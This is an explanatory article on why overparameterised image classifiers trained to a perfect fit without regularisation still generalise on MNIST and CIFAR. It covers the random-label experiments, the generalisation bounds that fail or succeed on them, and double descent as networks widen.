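# How overparameterised networks generalise when trained to zero training loss without regularisation on MNIST and CIFAR

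## The setting: plain networks, perfect fits and the classical expectation

A neural network for image classification is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss, a measure of misfit on a set of labelled images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a small random batch of the images for each step. A network generalises if it also does well on test images that were not used in training.

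Many networks have far more weights than there are training images, enough to fit any set of training labels. Researchers have trained such networks to a perfect fit on two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, without the usual regularisation, and found test accuracy well above chance. Statisticians had long expected such models to do badly on new data unless they were regularised.

### The two datasets

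*The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each a 28×28 grid of grey levels with a label from 0 to 9. About 250 people wrote the training digits and none of them wrote any of the test digits, so a network cannot score well on the test set just by learning the training writers' handwriting. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph has 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers.

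Random guessing gets 10% right on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but beating chance means much less on MNIST. In LeCun and colleagues' table of results, a linear classifier with no hidden layer gets 88% of the test digits right. A nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the training set and labels a new digit by the closest stored ones, gets about 97%. So a method can memorise the MNIST training set and still do well on new digits. CIFAR-10 is harder, and Krizhevsky lists a convolutional network with 18% test error as a baseline.

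### Layers and weights

In a fully connected layer, each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. This design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional layer does, because each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image and the same weights are used at every position. A 5×5 filter over three colour channels needs 75 weights and a bias regardless of image size, while one fully connected unit on a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 weights and a bias. A plain network here means a fully connected or convolutional network without normalisation layers, dropout or residual connections, which are all explained below.

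The weights add up quickly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units on CIFAR-10 images cropped to their central 28×28 pixels. Each crop has 28×28×3 = 2,352 values, so the count, biases included, is

2,352×512 + 512 + 512×10 + 10 = 1,209,866.

The network has about 24 weights for each of the 50,000 training images. A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training set, which usually means more weights than examples.

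Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can give any desired outputs on n distinct examples of d values each. Their construction projects the images onto a line so that no two land on the same point, then puts them in order. Each image gets its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that image's point and above the previous one. The first image then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on, so one can solve for the output weights one at a time. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images this takes 102,352 weights, under a tenth of what the 512-unit network has. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the 512-unit network, since the construction needs 50,000 hidden units, but in practice that network came within one per cent of fitting 50,000 random labels.

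### Zero error is not zero loss

Training error is the share of training images the network misclassifies. Training loss is the smooth quantity that gradient descent lowers. "Interpolation", the usual word for fitting every training example, can mean zero error or zero loss, and the difference matters for much of the theory.

The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the correct class has score s_c and the other classes have scores s_i, the loss on one image is

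ln(1 + Σ exp(s_i − s_c)), summed over the wrong classes.

The cross-entropy loss is always above zero because exponentials are always positive. Suppose a network classifies every image correctly, with the right class scoring 2 points above each of the nine others. The loss is ln(1 + 9e⁻²), about 0.80. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by five leaves every prediction unchanged, because the scores keep their ranking, but the lead grows to 10 points and the loss drops to about 0.0004. Multiplying by ten instead reduces it to about 0.00000002. Scaling up the last layer in this way lowers the loss of any network that classifies every image correctly, so no finite weights reach the minimum.

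Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed the training of linear classifiers. They proved that if some linear rule classifies all the data correctly, gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss to zero, roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, while the size of the weight vector grows without limit.

A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so an average training loss below about 0.000014 over 50,000 images guarantees zero training error. But the loss can still be high when the error is zero. If every correct class scores only slightly higher than the others, the average loss can be close to ln 10, about 2.3, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal scores.

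Square loss instead compares the scores with fixed targets, say 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, and adds up the squared differences. A large enough network can match every target exactly with finite weights. Scaling up the scores from there increases the loss because they overshoot the targets.

"Trained to convergence" means different things for square loss and cross-entropy. With square loss, the training loss can reach zero to within rounding and the weights settle. With cross-entropy, the weights never settle, so experimenters stop at some small loss or after a fixed number of passes through the data, and a reported loss of zero is a very small positive number. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) slightly altered cross-entropy so that training could reach a loss of exactly zero. Their loss matches cross-entropy until the correct class's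 score is 11 ahead, and is zero once that score leads every other class's by 13.

### What has to be removed

Six common techniques could account for good test accuracy on their own, or blur what a perfect fit means.

- Weight decay adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the loss. This is an outright preference for small weights, and it moves the minimum too: with the penalty in place, even cross-entropy has a finite best solution.
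- Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. Training then fits a shifting collection of thinned networks, and the full network used at test time behaves something like their average.
- Data augmentation replaces each training image by random crops, flips or recolourings of it. That brings in outside knowledge (a truck moved two pixels left is still a truck). Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, also note that the model never meets exactly the same example twice, which makes it unclear what fitting the training set would amount to.
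- Early stopping means halting when the error on a separate validation set stops falling. The resulting network may never have fitted its training data, and the validation labels have helped to choose it.
- Batch normalisation shifts and rescales values inside the network using their mean and spread over the current batch. It speeds up training, but it also makes the output for one image depend on which others happen to share its batch. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020), a review of machine learning methods, gives this randomness as the reason it regularises.
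- Residual connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, so that the block computes x + f(x). Hardt and Recht explain the benefit through the gradients, which in a deep network are products of many matrices and tend to explode or vanish; the added x keeps each factor close to the identity. The change also alters which functions the network computes at random weights, so a comparison with a plain network varies the search and the architecture together.

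Researchers can't remove every design choice, because any training run needs an optimiser, a step size, a batch size, starting weights and some arrangement of layers. Descriptions of the setup can also mislead. The small version of AlexNet (a well-known convolutional design) that Zhang and colleagues trained has no batch normalisation, but it isn't quite a plain network because it contains local response normalisation, an older layer that rescales each unit by the activity of others near it. Their central crop is preprocessing rather than augmentation, because it is the same for an image every time.

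### The classical expectation

Hardt and Recht begin with a case where a perfect fit isn't worrying, a single predictor chosen before looking at the data. If its true error rate is above ε, the probability that it classifies all n random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). With 50,000 examples, a perfect score gives 99% confidence that the true error is below 0.01%.

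Training breaks the premise, because it picks the predictor after the data are in. The standard repair is to add up the probability of a lucky perfect score over every predictor that training could have returned. With N candidates, the guarantee at confidence 1 − δ weakens to

true error ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If the 512-unit network stores each weight in 32 bits, ln N is about 26.8 million. Dividing it by 50,000 gives an upper bound on the error rate of roughly 537, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

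Finer measures count the labellings a network can produce instead of its weight settings, but they have the same problem. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well the best function in a class matches labels chosen by coin flips, on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is close to its maximum of 1 for networks that can fit random labels, so the resulting bound is again trivial.

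The textbook picture that goes with this reasoning is a U-shaped curve. As a model grows, test error first falls, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit accidents of the sample. The generalisation gap, test error minus training error, widens. On this view a model at or beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero, is well into the bad region and needs regularisation to bring it back. (Measured curves for networks often come down again past the threshold.)

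None of this proves that a large network will fail, because a useless upper bound only means there is no guarantee. But there is reason to take the classical expectation seriously, since perfect fits that generalise badly do exist. The construction above can fit the 50,000 training images with their correct labels together with the 10,000 test images, each given a wrong label. As long as no two images are identical, 122,352 weights are enough. The resulting network has zero training error and gets every test image wrong. A perfect fit to the training data exists for each of the 10^10,000 ways of labelling the test set, and the training data alone can't be used to distinguish them. The average test accuracy over those labellings is 10%.

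### Two meanings of "implicit regularisation"

Something must favour the good fits, and the usual name for it is implicit regularisation. Unfortunately the literature uses the term in two ways.

In the narrow sense, implicit regularisation is a bias that comes from the optimiser. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks to zero loss without weight decay or dropout, and suggested that the optimisation was directing the weights towards a perfect fit of low complexity, though they couldn't say which kind of complexity. Soudry and colleagues use the term the same way and stress that the bias depends on the algorithm. It changes when gradient descent is replaced by an adaptive method such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately.

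In the broad sense, implicit regularisation is anything that helps generalisation without having been added as a constraint. Zhang and colleagues discuss early stopping and batch normalisation under this heading. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, found usage of the term inconsistent and proposed that implicit regularisation comes from "characteristics of the network architecture, the training data or the learning algorithm" that were not designed to limit capacity. Their definition includes convolutional layers and also data augmentation, which Zhang and colleagues had classed as explicit. Reclassifying augmentation is reasonable, because it doesn't shrink the set of functions a network can represent. It still has to be left out of these experiments, because it supplies information that the training set lacks.

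In the broad sense, implicit regularisation covers whatever remains once the penalties are gone, so crediting generalisation to it can hardly be wrong and explains very little. The narrow claim, that the optimiser is the cause, can be tested, because it is false if a quite different search method finds perfect fits that are just as good. Here implicit regularisation means a preference among perfect fits that nobody added as a penalty, and mainly the part due to the optimiser. Optimiser bias is that part, including the effects of step size, batch size and starting point. Architectural bias is the part due to which functions a network design produces most readily, whatever the search method.

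What selects a good perfect fit from among the many bad ones? One candidate is the training algorithm's implicit preference, which is still among the four organising questions of Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*. Neyshabur and colleagues assumed that the vast majority of a large network's perfect fits would overfit badly, which would make the optimiser responsible for nearly all of the selection. But they did not measure how common such fits are, and counting labellings, as above, doesn't settle it, because some labellings may occupy far more of the network's weight space than others. If good fits fill most of the region where the training error is zero, almost any search will land on one, so the optimiser needs to favour them only if they are rare.

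## Test accuracy when the regularisers are switched off

Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks with and without weight decay, data augmentation and batch normalisation. If these techniques were the main influence on which perfect fit a network reached, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 should fall towards chance (10%) without them. They also trained the networks on scrambled labels and scrambled images to see how much the networks could memorise.

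### The networks and the training recipe

The CIFAR-10 experiments used five networks, each with between 1.2 and 1.8 million weights for 50,000 training images.

- Two are fully connected, with one and three hidden layers of 512 units.
- The small AlexNet has two rounds of 5×5 convolution, 3×3 max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each patch) and local response normalisation. Fully connected layers of 384 and 192 units follow.
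- The small Inception is a cut-down version of a Google design in which 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions run side by side. It has many batch normalisation layers.
- The fifth network is the same Inception with every batch normalisation layer taken out.

Zhang and colleagues divided the pixel values by 255, cropped each image to its centre, then subtracted the image's own mean and divided by its own (slightly adjusted) standard deviation. This normalisation happens once, before the image enters the network, so the network can still be plain. They trained with SGD and momentum, which carries 0.9 of each step into the next. The step size began at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and shrank by 5% after every pass through the data. Even in an endless run, the step sizes would add up to only 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 passes at the starting size. The weights therefore nearly stop changing, even under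 a loss like cross-entropy that has no finite minimum.

None of the five networks used dropout. The two fully connected networks and the Inception without batch normalisation also had no normalisation layers, but AlexNet used local response normalisation.

### The CIFAR-10 results

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The augmentation was random cropping, and a dash marks a combination with no reported result.

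| Network | Weights | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

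Every network in the last column had a training accuracy of 100.0%, so its generalisation gap equals its test error. The gap is 18 points for the plain Inception and almost 50 points for the fully connected network with one hidden layer. Test accuracy is far above chance for all of the networks.

Random cropping adds 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points of test accuracy, depending on the network and whether weight decay is on. Batch normalisation adds 3.0 points with weight decay and 3.8 without. Weight decay adds only 1.3 to 1.6 points for AlexNet and about 1 point for Inception without batch normalisation and the deeper fully connected network. For the other two networks, its effect is under 0.3 points and sometimes negative. Effects that small can't be distinguished from zero, because sampling 10,000 test images gives a standard error of about 0.35 points near 85% accuracy and 0.5 near 50%, and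 the table reports no spread over repeated runs.

Removing all the regularisers from Inception lowers its accuracy from 89.05% to 82.00%, which means about 64% more mistakes. The choice of network affects accuracy much more. Without regularisers, Inception is still slightly more accurate than AlexNet with both cropping and weight decay, and it is almost 30 points more accurate than the best unregularised fully connected network, which has slightly more weights.

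Early stopping wouldn't have helped either. Zhang and colleagues tracked test accuracy during training and saw no potential gain from stopping sooner on CIFAR-10.

Switching off the regularisers reduced test accuracy more on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10. The full-size Inception V3, which has batch normalisation, reached 77.84% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and 59.80% with none of the three. With augmentation alone it reached 72.95%. Early stopping could have raised the accuracy of the unregularised run to 63.16%. Even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but the 18-point loss is a good reason not to conclude from the CIFAR-10 table that regularisers hardly matter.

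Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error, and that it acts more like a tuning parameter. The table supports their claim that it isn't necessary, while their claim that it isn't sufficient rests on the experiments with random labels.

### Other measurements of the same costs

Switching off a regulariser without adjusting anything else probably overstates its value. Hardt and Recht, two of the five researchers who ran the original experiments, point out that the unregularised Inception reached almost 86% test accuracy even with its learning rate unchanged. *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) raises the same issue about its own comparisons, since a learning rate chosen with weight decay and dropout is unlikely to be the best one without them.

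Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained VGG-16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. They tuned each version separately on a validation set, and the version without batch normalisation ended up with a learning rate ten times smaller. They list no augmentation, weight decay or dropout, but they did use early stopping on the validation error. Both versions classified about 99.98% of the training images correctly. Over four random starts, test accuracy averaged 86.0% with batch normalisation and 79.4% without, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.1 points respectively.

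Switching off the regularisers lowers test accuracy by 6.6 points here, more than Zhang and colleagues found, despite the tuning. Depth may be part of the reason, since batch normalisation makes deep networks easier to train, but the two experiments also differ in optimiser and stopping rule. The plain VGG-16 has about 14.7 million convolutional weights, nine times as many as the small Inception, but scores a little lower than the plain Inception did in 2016.

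Other experiments also found that augmentation improves accuracy more than weight decay does. Hernández-García and König found that weight decay and dropout together raised accuracy by 3.02% on average relative to an unregularised baseline, much less than augmentation did. When they removed both from networks that already used augmentation, keeping all other settings the same, accuracy rose in four of eight cases. *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* reports that removing both from a wide residual network trained with augmentation lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.13 points. Both removal results come from networks trained with augmentation, so they mostly show that weight decay and dropout add little when augmentation is already used.

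A regulariser can also reduce accuracy if its strength is wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example of a network trained on 40 CIFAR-10 photographs each of cats and trucks. Without regularisation, the network fitted all 80 and reached 78.8% accuracy on validation images. Weight decay alone lowered validation accuracy to 75.9% and training accuracy to 94.6%. Validation accuracy was 80.6% with augmentation alone and 82.3% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout together.

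The accuracy lost by removing residual connections is harder to isolate, because deep networks without them train slowly. *ResNet* (2025) compares 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and reports 89.9% accuracy with the connections and 86.0% without. Both networks used dropout and early stopping, and trained for at most 30 passes through the data, so some of the 3.9-point gap may come from slower fitting rather than from worse generalisation at an equally good fit.

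Switching off regularisers lowers test accuracy much less on MNIST than on CIFAR. Potgieter and colleagues trained a small network with four convolutional layers and stopped when training accuracy reached 100%, which is zero error but not zero loss. The network classified 99.15% of the test digits correctly without batch normalisation and 99.20% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between random starts.

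Plain fully connected networks do a bit worse on MNIST. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) reports 97.1% test accuracy for a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and no weight decay. The network has 118,282 weights, about two per training image, and was trained for only 2,000 steps of Adam, a little over two passes through the data. The result is therefore better evidence of how easy MNIST is than of how well networks generalise after fitting the training data perfectly. The nearest-neighbour rule scores about the same.

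At the other end, normalisation layers no longer seem to be needed for top accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zaied (2026), in *Geometry, Not Statistics*, replaced each batch normalisation layer of a residual network with a learned squashing function,

φ(x) = S·x / √(W² + x²),

where S and W are two numbers learned for each layer. The function keeps signals within bounds without using any batch statistics. With a matching change of activation function, the network averaged 97.17% over three runs, against 96.93% for the usual version with batch normalisation and ReLU. Both figures average the best accuracy seen during each run, which flatters them slightly. The network keeps its residual connections, and for the small diagnostic networks in the same work Zaied used random crops, flips and weight decay, so this is a long way from a plain, unregularised network.

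The plain Inception, at 82.0% accuracy, makes over six times as many mistakes as a model at 97.2%, but that gap also reflects ten years of better designs and training recipes. The 7-point drop within a single design is a better estimate of the effect of the techniques themselves.

### Random labels, shuffled pixels and noise images

An unregularised network might still generalise because training can only reach simple functions. If so, training should fail to fit data without a pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the pattern from the data while keeping the network and training settings the same.

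In the main version they replaced all 50,000 training labels with classes drawn at random, which stayed fixed for the whole run. Both versions of Inception and the deeper fully connected network reached 100.0% training accuracy. AlexNet reached 99.82% and the network with one hidden layer 99.34%, which leaves about 90 and 330 images wrong. These two can't have converged to exactly zero loss, although the accompanying text describes them as doing so. Test accuracy was between 9.8% and 10.6%, because the training labels carried no information about the test images.

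The fitting was surprisingly easy. It started more slowly, because at first the errors on different images pull the weights in unrelated directions, but then it converged quickly. The total training time grew only by a small constant factor, with no change to the learning rate or its schedule.

They then varied the share of scrambled labels. Each label was replaced with probability p by a class drawn at random, which is the correct one a tenth of the time. At p = 0.5, about 55% of the labels are still right and each wrong class has only about 5%, so the true pattern is easy to make out in principle. The networks fitted all the labels, right and wrong, at every level of p. Test error after convergence rose steadily from its normal value to 90%. At the levels in between, a single network had memorised thousands of false labels and still did better than chance on new images. (Later experiments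 with noisy labels belong with the effects of continued training.)

Three more versions kept the true labels and damaged the images, using the small Inception:

- For shuffled pixels, they drew one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and applied it to every training and test image. The information is all still there, but neighbouring pixels no longer belong together.
- For random pixels, every image got its own rearrangement, which leaves only its collection of pixel values.
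- For noise images, they drew all the pixels from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the real data.

The network fitted the training set in each case. It began to converge sooner on random pixels and on noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images lie further apart than real photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to fit arbitrary labels to them. A convolutional network's built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels evidently doesn't stop it from memorising.

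Regularisation doesn't reliably stop networks from memorising random labels, so it isn't sufficient by itself to control generalisation error. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay on. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with weight decay and dropout fitted 91.18% of its random training labels. AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. Yet removing weight decay lowered its test accuracy on the true labels by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

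### Why a measure that ignores the labels can't explain the difference

Suppose a theorem gives an upper limit on the generalisation gap, calculated from the network design, the training images and their number, but not from the labels. The limit is then the same for random labels as for the true ones. With random labels, the plain Inception had a training error of zero and a test error of 90%, so the limit must be at least 0.9, although the measured gap with the true labels was 0.18. For a network with zero training error, the theorem therefore cannot guarantee a test accuracy above 10%, which is what guessing gets.

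This rules out explanations based on complexity measures that don't depend on the actual labels. One such measure is Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum for these networks. Another is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way.

Uniform stability describes the training algorithm rather than the set of functions the network can represent. It is the most that the loss on any example can change when one training example is swapped for another, and a small value guarantees a small generalisation gap. But the definition takes the worst case over all possible training sets, including those with random labels, so the same value applies to true and random labels. Weaker notions of stability do take the data into account, but Zhang and colleagues considered them hard to use. The weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalisation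 error itself.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the classical account can't be defended by counting only the functions that training actually reaches, which may be far fewer than those the network can represent. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) calls the size of this reachable set the effective capacity. If the set were simple in the classical sense, training error would be a good guide to test error whatever the labels were. With random labels the test error has to be high, so the training error would have to be high too, but it is close to zero. The same search finds good networks on real data and useless ones on random data, so the reachable set contains both.

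Training might be able to reach every kind of function and still settle on one that generalises whenever such a function fits the data. The random-label test is consistent with this, because with random labels there is no such function to find. The test rules out a hard limit on what can be learned, but the optimiser and the architecture could each still have an implicit bias towards functions that generalise.

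Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) concluded in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that we may learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance. This is correct for guarantees that must cover every possible labelling, but it doesn't refute the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that these networks don't meet the theorems' conditions, so they have no guarantee. The guarantees cover the worst case over all possible tasks, and a very flexible model may still suit the particular tasks it is used on. Zhao likewise takes the result to show only that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak.

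### Measures that do depend on the labels

The 2021 restatement repeats the original experiments and adds a short survey of later work. It also turns the randomisation into a general test of proposed measures of generalisation. A researcher calculates the measure for a network trained on the true labels and for one trained on random labels. If the two values are the same, the measure can't be a good one.

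The simplest way to bound a network's true error is to measure its error on images held out of training. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) builds guarantees on such validation sets. For one network and m held-out images that played no part in choosing it, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), with confidence 1 − δ. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, that is 1.2 points, regardless of how many weights the network has. A measured error of 18% then means a true error below 19.3%. This guarantee is sound, but it doesn't explain why the network generalises.

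Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the most direct criticism. He argues that older theory already passes the test, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". One of his examples is a refinement of the counting bound for N candidate networks. Instead of treating all candidates alike, one gives each network h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with confidence 1 − δ, for every network at once,

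true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

If a code fixed in advance can compress a network to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly C·ln 2. The bound uses the compressed size of the trained network, which can depend on the labels, rather than the number of weights.

A network that fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error below about 26%, with 95% confidence. If a network fits 50,000 random labels instead, its compressed form must contain those labels, because anyone with the images and the network can recover them. Random labels from ten classes take about 166,000 bits to store, which raises the bound to 107%. That is uninformative, since an error rate can't exceed 100%. The measure therefore passes the test, because it gives a useful bound only where generalisation is possible. The best bound Wilson cites for CIFAR-10, from Lotfi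 and colleagues in 2022, is a true error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of weights.

Wilson also argues that models other than neural networks can fit noise and still generalise. He shows this with a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on functions and updates it with the data. When he fits it to CIFAR-10 with more and more altered labels, it reaches zero training error each time, and its accuracy on new images declines gradually, as in the experiments with partly corrupted labels. Zhang and colleagues' kernel regressions also support this.

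The criticism refutes the strongest reading of the 2016 result, that no existing theory can distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't fully explain the accuracies in the table. The compression bound holds for any code fixed in advance, even one that gives short descriptions to very complicated networks. It works because few networks can have short descriptions under a given code, so it is very unlikely that any of them would fit 50,000 labels and then fail on new images. The bound doesn't explain why training on real photographs ends at a network with a short description when the same procedure can also end at one without.

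## How test error changes as networks get wider

According to the classical U-shaped curve, once a network is large enough to fit every training image, adding more units will raise its test error. Researchers have tested this by training the same network design at many widths. Width is the number of units or convolutional channels in each layer.

### Networks with one hidden layer

In 2014 Neyshabur and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer of H ReLU units on images shrunk to 100 pixels. They used 50,000 training images from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10, and kept another 10,000 from each for validation. They ran SGD in batches of 100, with a step size that started at 0.1 and shrank by 1% after every pass through the data, and momentum that rose from 0.5 to 0.9. They used no weight decay, dropout, augmentation or batch normalisation. Their modified cross-entropy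 allowed training to reach zero loss as well as zero error.

On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling beyond that width. The networks have no biases, and each hidden unit has 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, so a network with H hidden units has 110·H weights. With 32 units, that is 3,520 weights for 50,000 images, or one for every 14 images. The weights don't outnumber the images until H is about 455, and test error didn't rise past that point either. On CIFAR-10, test error also kept falling after training error reached zero.

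Test error may fall with width because wider networks can represent the true pattern more accurately. To test this, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with 4 hidden units on all the MNIST images, including the test images, and then changed every label that differed from the network's prediction to match it. They did the same for CIFAR-10 with 16 units. A network of the same size can label every image in each "censored" dataset correctly, so extra width no longer helps with representation. They then trained networks of many widths on 2,000 of the censored images. Test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero.

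They also tried to provoke overfitting by randomly changing 5% of the censored labels. A wide network has plenty of spare weights for memorising wrong labels, which could have worsened its predictions on other images. Test error still fell with width, with no significant overfitting. In a third comparison, with 2,000 images and their original labels, they added weight decay at the strength that did best on validation images. This reduced test error slightly, and wider networks still did better. Each result is averaged over five runs, but the small training set of 2,000 images makes these results weaker evidence about the full datasets than the main experiment.

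Neyshabur and colleagues suggested, by analogy with matrix factorisation, that the optimiser may tend to find perfect fits with small weights, and that wider networks allow better fits of this kind. Conjugate gradient descent on the full training set gave almost identical results, so the randomness of SGD doesn't seem to be needed. But the experiments can't show that the optimiser is responsible, because widening a network also changes which functions its weights most readily produce.

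### Error and loss in wider convolutional networks

Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory IIIb*, widened a five-layer convolutional network until it had far more weights than CIFAR-10 has training images. They trained it with SGD on cross-entropy loss, without augmentation or weight decay. The share of test images it misclassified did not rise with width, but its average cross-entropy on the test images rose somewhat.

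Scaling up a network's class scores lowers the loss on correctly classified images, but it can raise the loss on misclassified ones. Suppose a wrong class scores 2 points higher than the right one and the other classes score far lower. The loss on that image is ln(1 + e²), about 2.1. Multiplying all the scores by five raises the loss to about 10, but the image still counts as one mistake.

Poggio and colleagues kept batch normalisation in several of their experiments because it helped the networks reach zero training error faster. They did not specify which experiments, so these networks may have used it. They also stress that their theory explains why test error doesn't rise with width, but not why it is low.

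### The peak at the interpolation threshold

Some experiments show test error rising with width, but only over a narrow range. Test error first follows the classical U shape, peaks near the interpolation threshold, then falls again, typically below its earlier minimum. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this curve "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). Wilson points out that Opper had described such curves about three decades earlier, and that linear models show them too.

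Belkin and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, using square loss and no regularisation. A network with H hidden units has 785·H + 10·(H + 1) parameters (weights and biases). Test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The peak is at ten times the number of images because a perfect fit under square loss requires satisfying 4,000 × 10 equations, one for each of the ten class scores on each image.

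This curve is harder to interpret because the training procedure changed at the threshold, where test error peaks. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, and training stopped at zero error. Above it, the networks started from random weights and trained for 6,000 passes through the data. However, Belkin and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with random starts throughout, and the double descent was still clear, although the results varied much more between runs.

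*A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) found a sharp peak in test error in plain networks with five hidden layers. The networks learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using each image's first 10 principal components as input instead of its pixels. They had up to 3,000 units per layer and were trained on 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images without explicit regularisation. The hinge loss used is zero for an image once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, so training can reach exactly zero loss with finite weights.

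Spigler and colleagues compare the threshold to jamming in physics, an analogy from the earlier paper *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018). Grains in a box can avoid overlapping until there are too many of them, and then they lock into place. In a network, the training images are the constraints and the weights provide the room to move. Each unfitted image can curve the loss upwards in only one direction of weight space, so training can get stuck only if enough unfitted images remain to block every direction that would otherwise lead downhill. For ReLU networks, they estimate that this takes at least one unfitted image for every four weights, so a network with more than four weights per training image shouldn't get stuck. The estimate rests partly on measured properties of the loss and isn't a proof. In practice, MNIST took significantly fewer weights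 to fit than random data did, and the number of weights needed grew more slowly than the number of images.

Test error peaked at the threshold for all three training set sizes, then fell slowly as the networks widened. The lowest test error reached during each run did not peak there, so early stopping would have removed the peak.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in larger convolutional networks. Each network had four convolutional layers, with k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and one fully connected layer. At k = 64 the network has 1,558,026 weights. Every network used batch normalisation, so these were not plain convolutional networks, but the main experiments used no weight decay or dropout. They trained the networks with SGD for 500,000 steps, with or without random crops and flips.

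On CIFAR-10 with true labels, test error levelled off around the threshold but did not peak. When Nakkiran and colleagues gave 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label, a peak appeared. More label noise made the peak more prominent and moved it to wider networks, because wrong labels take more weights to fit. Data augmentation also moved the peak to wider networks. On CIFAR-100, which sorts similar photographs into 100 classes, a peak appeared even with true labels and no augmentation.

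| Experiment | Training labels | Loss | Batch normalisation | Augmentation | Peak in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | MNIST and CIFAR-10, true | Altered cross-entropy | No | No | None reported |
| Poggio and colleagues | CIFAR-10, true | Cross-entropy | Unclear | No | None reported |
| Belkin and colleagues | MNIST, true | Square | No | No | Yes |
| Spigler and colleagues | MNIST, odd or even | Hinge | No | No | Yes |
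| Nakkiran and colleagues | CIFAR-10, true | Cross-entropy | Yes | With and without | Plateau |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 10–20% wrong | Cross-entropy | Yes | With and without | Yes |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | CIFAR-100, true | Cross-entropy | Yes | No | Yes |

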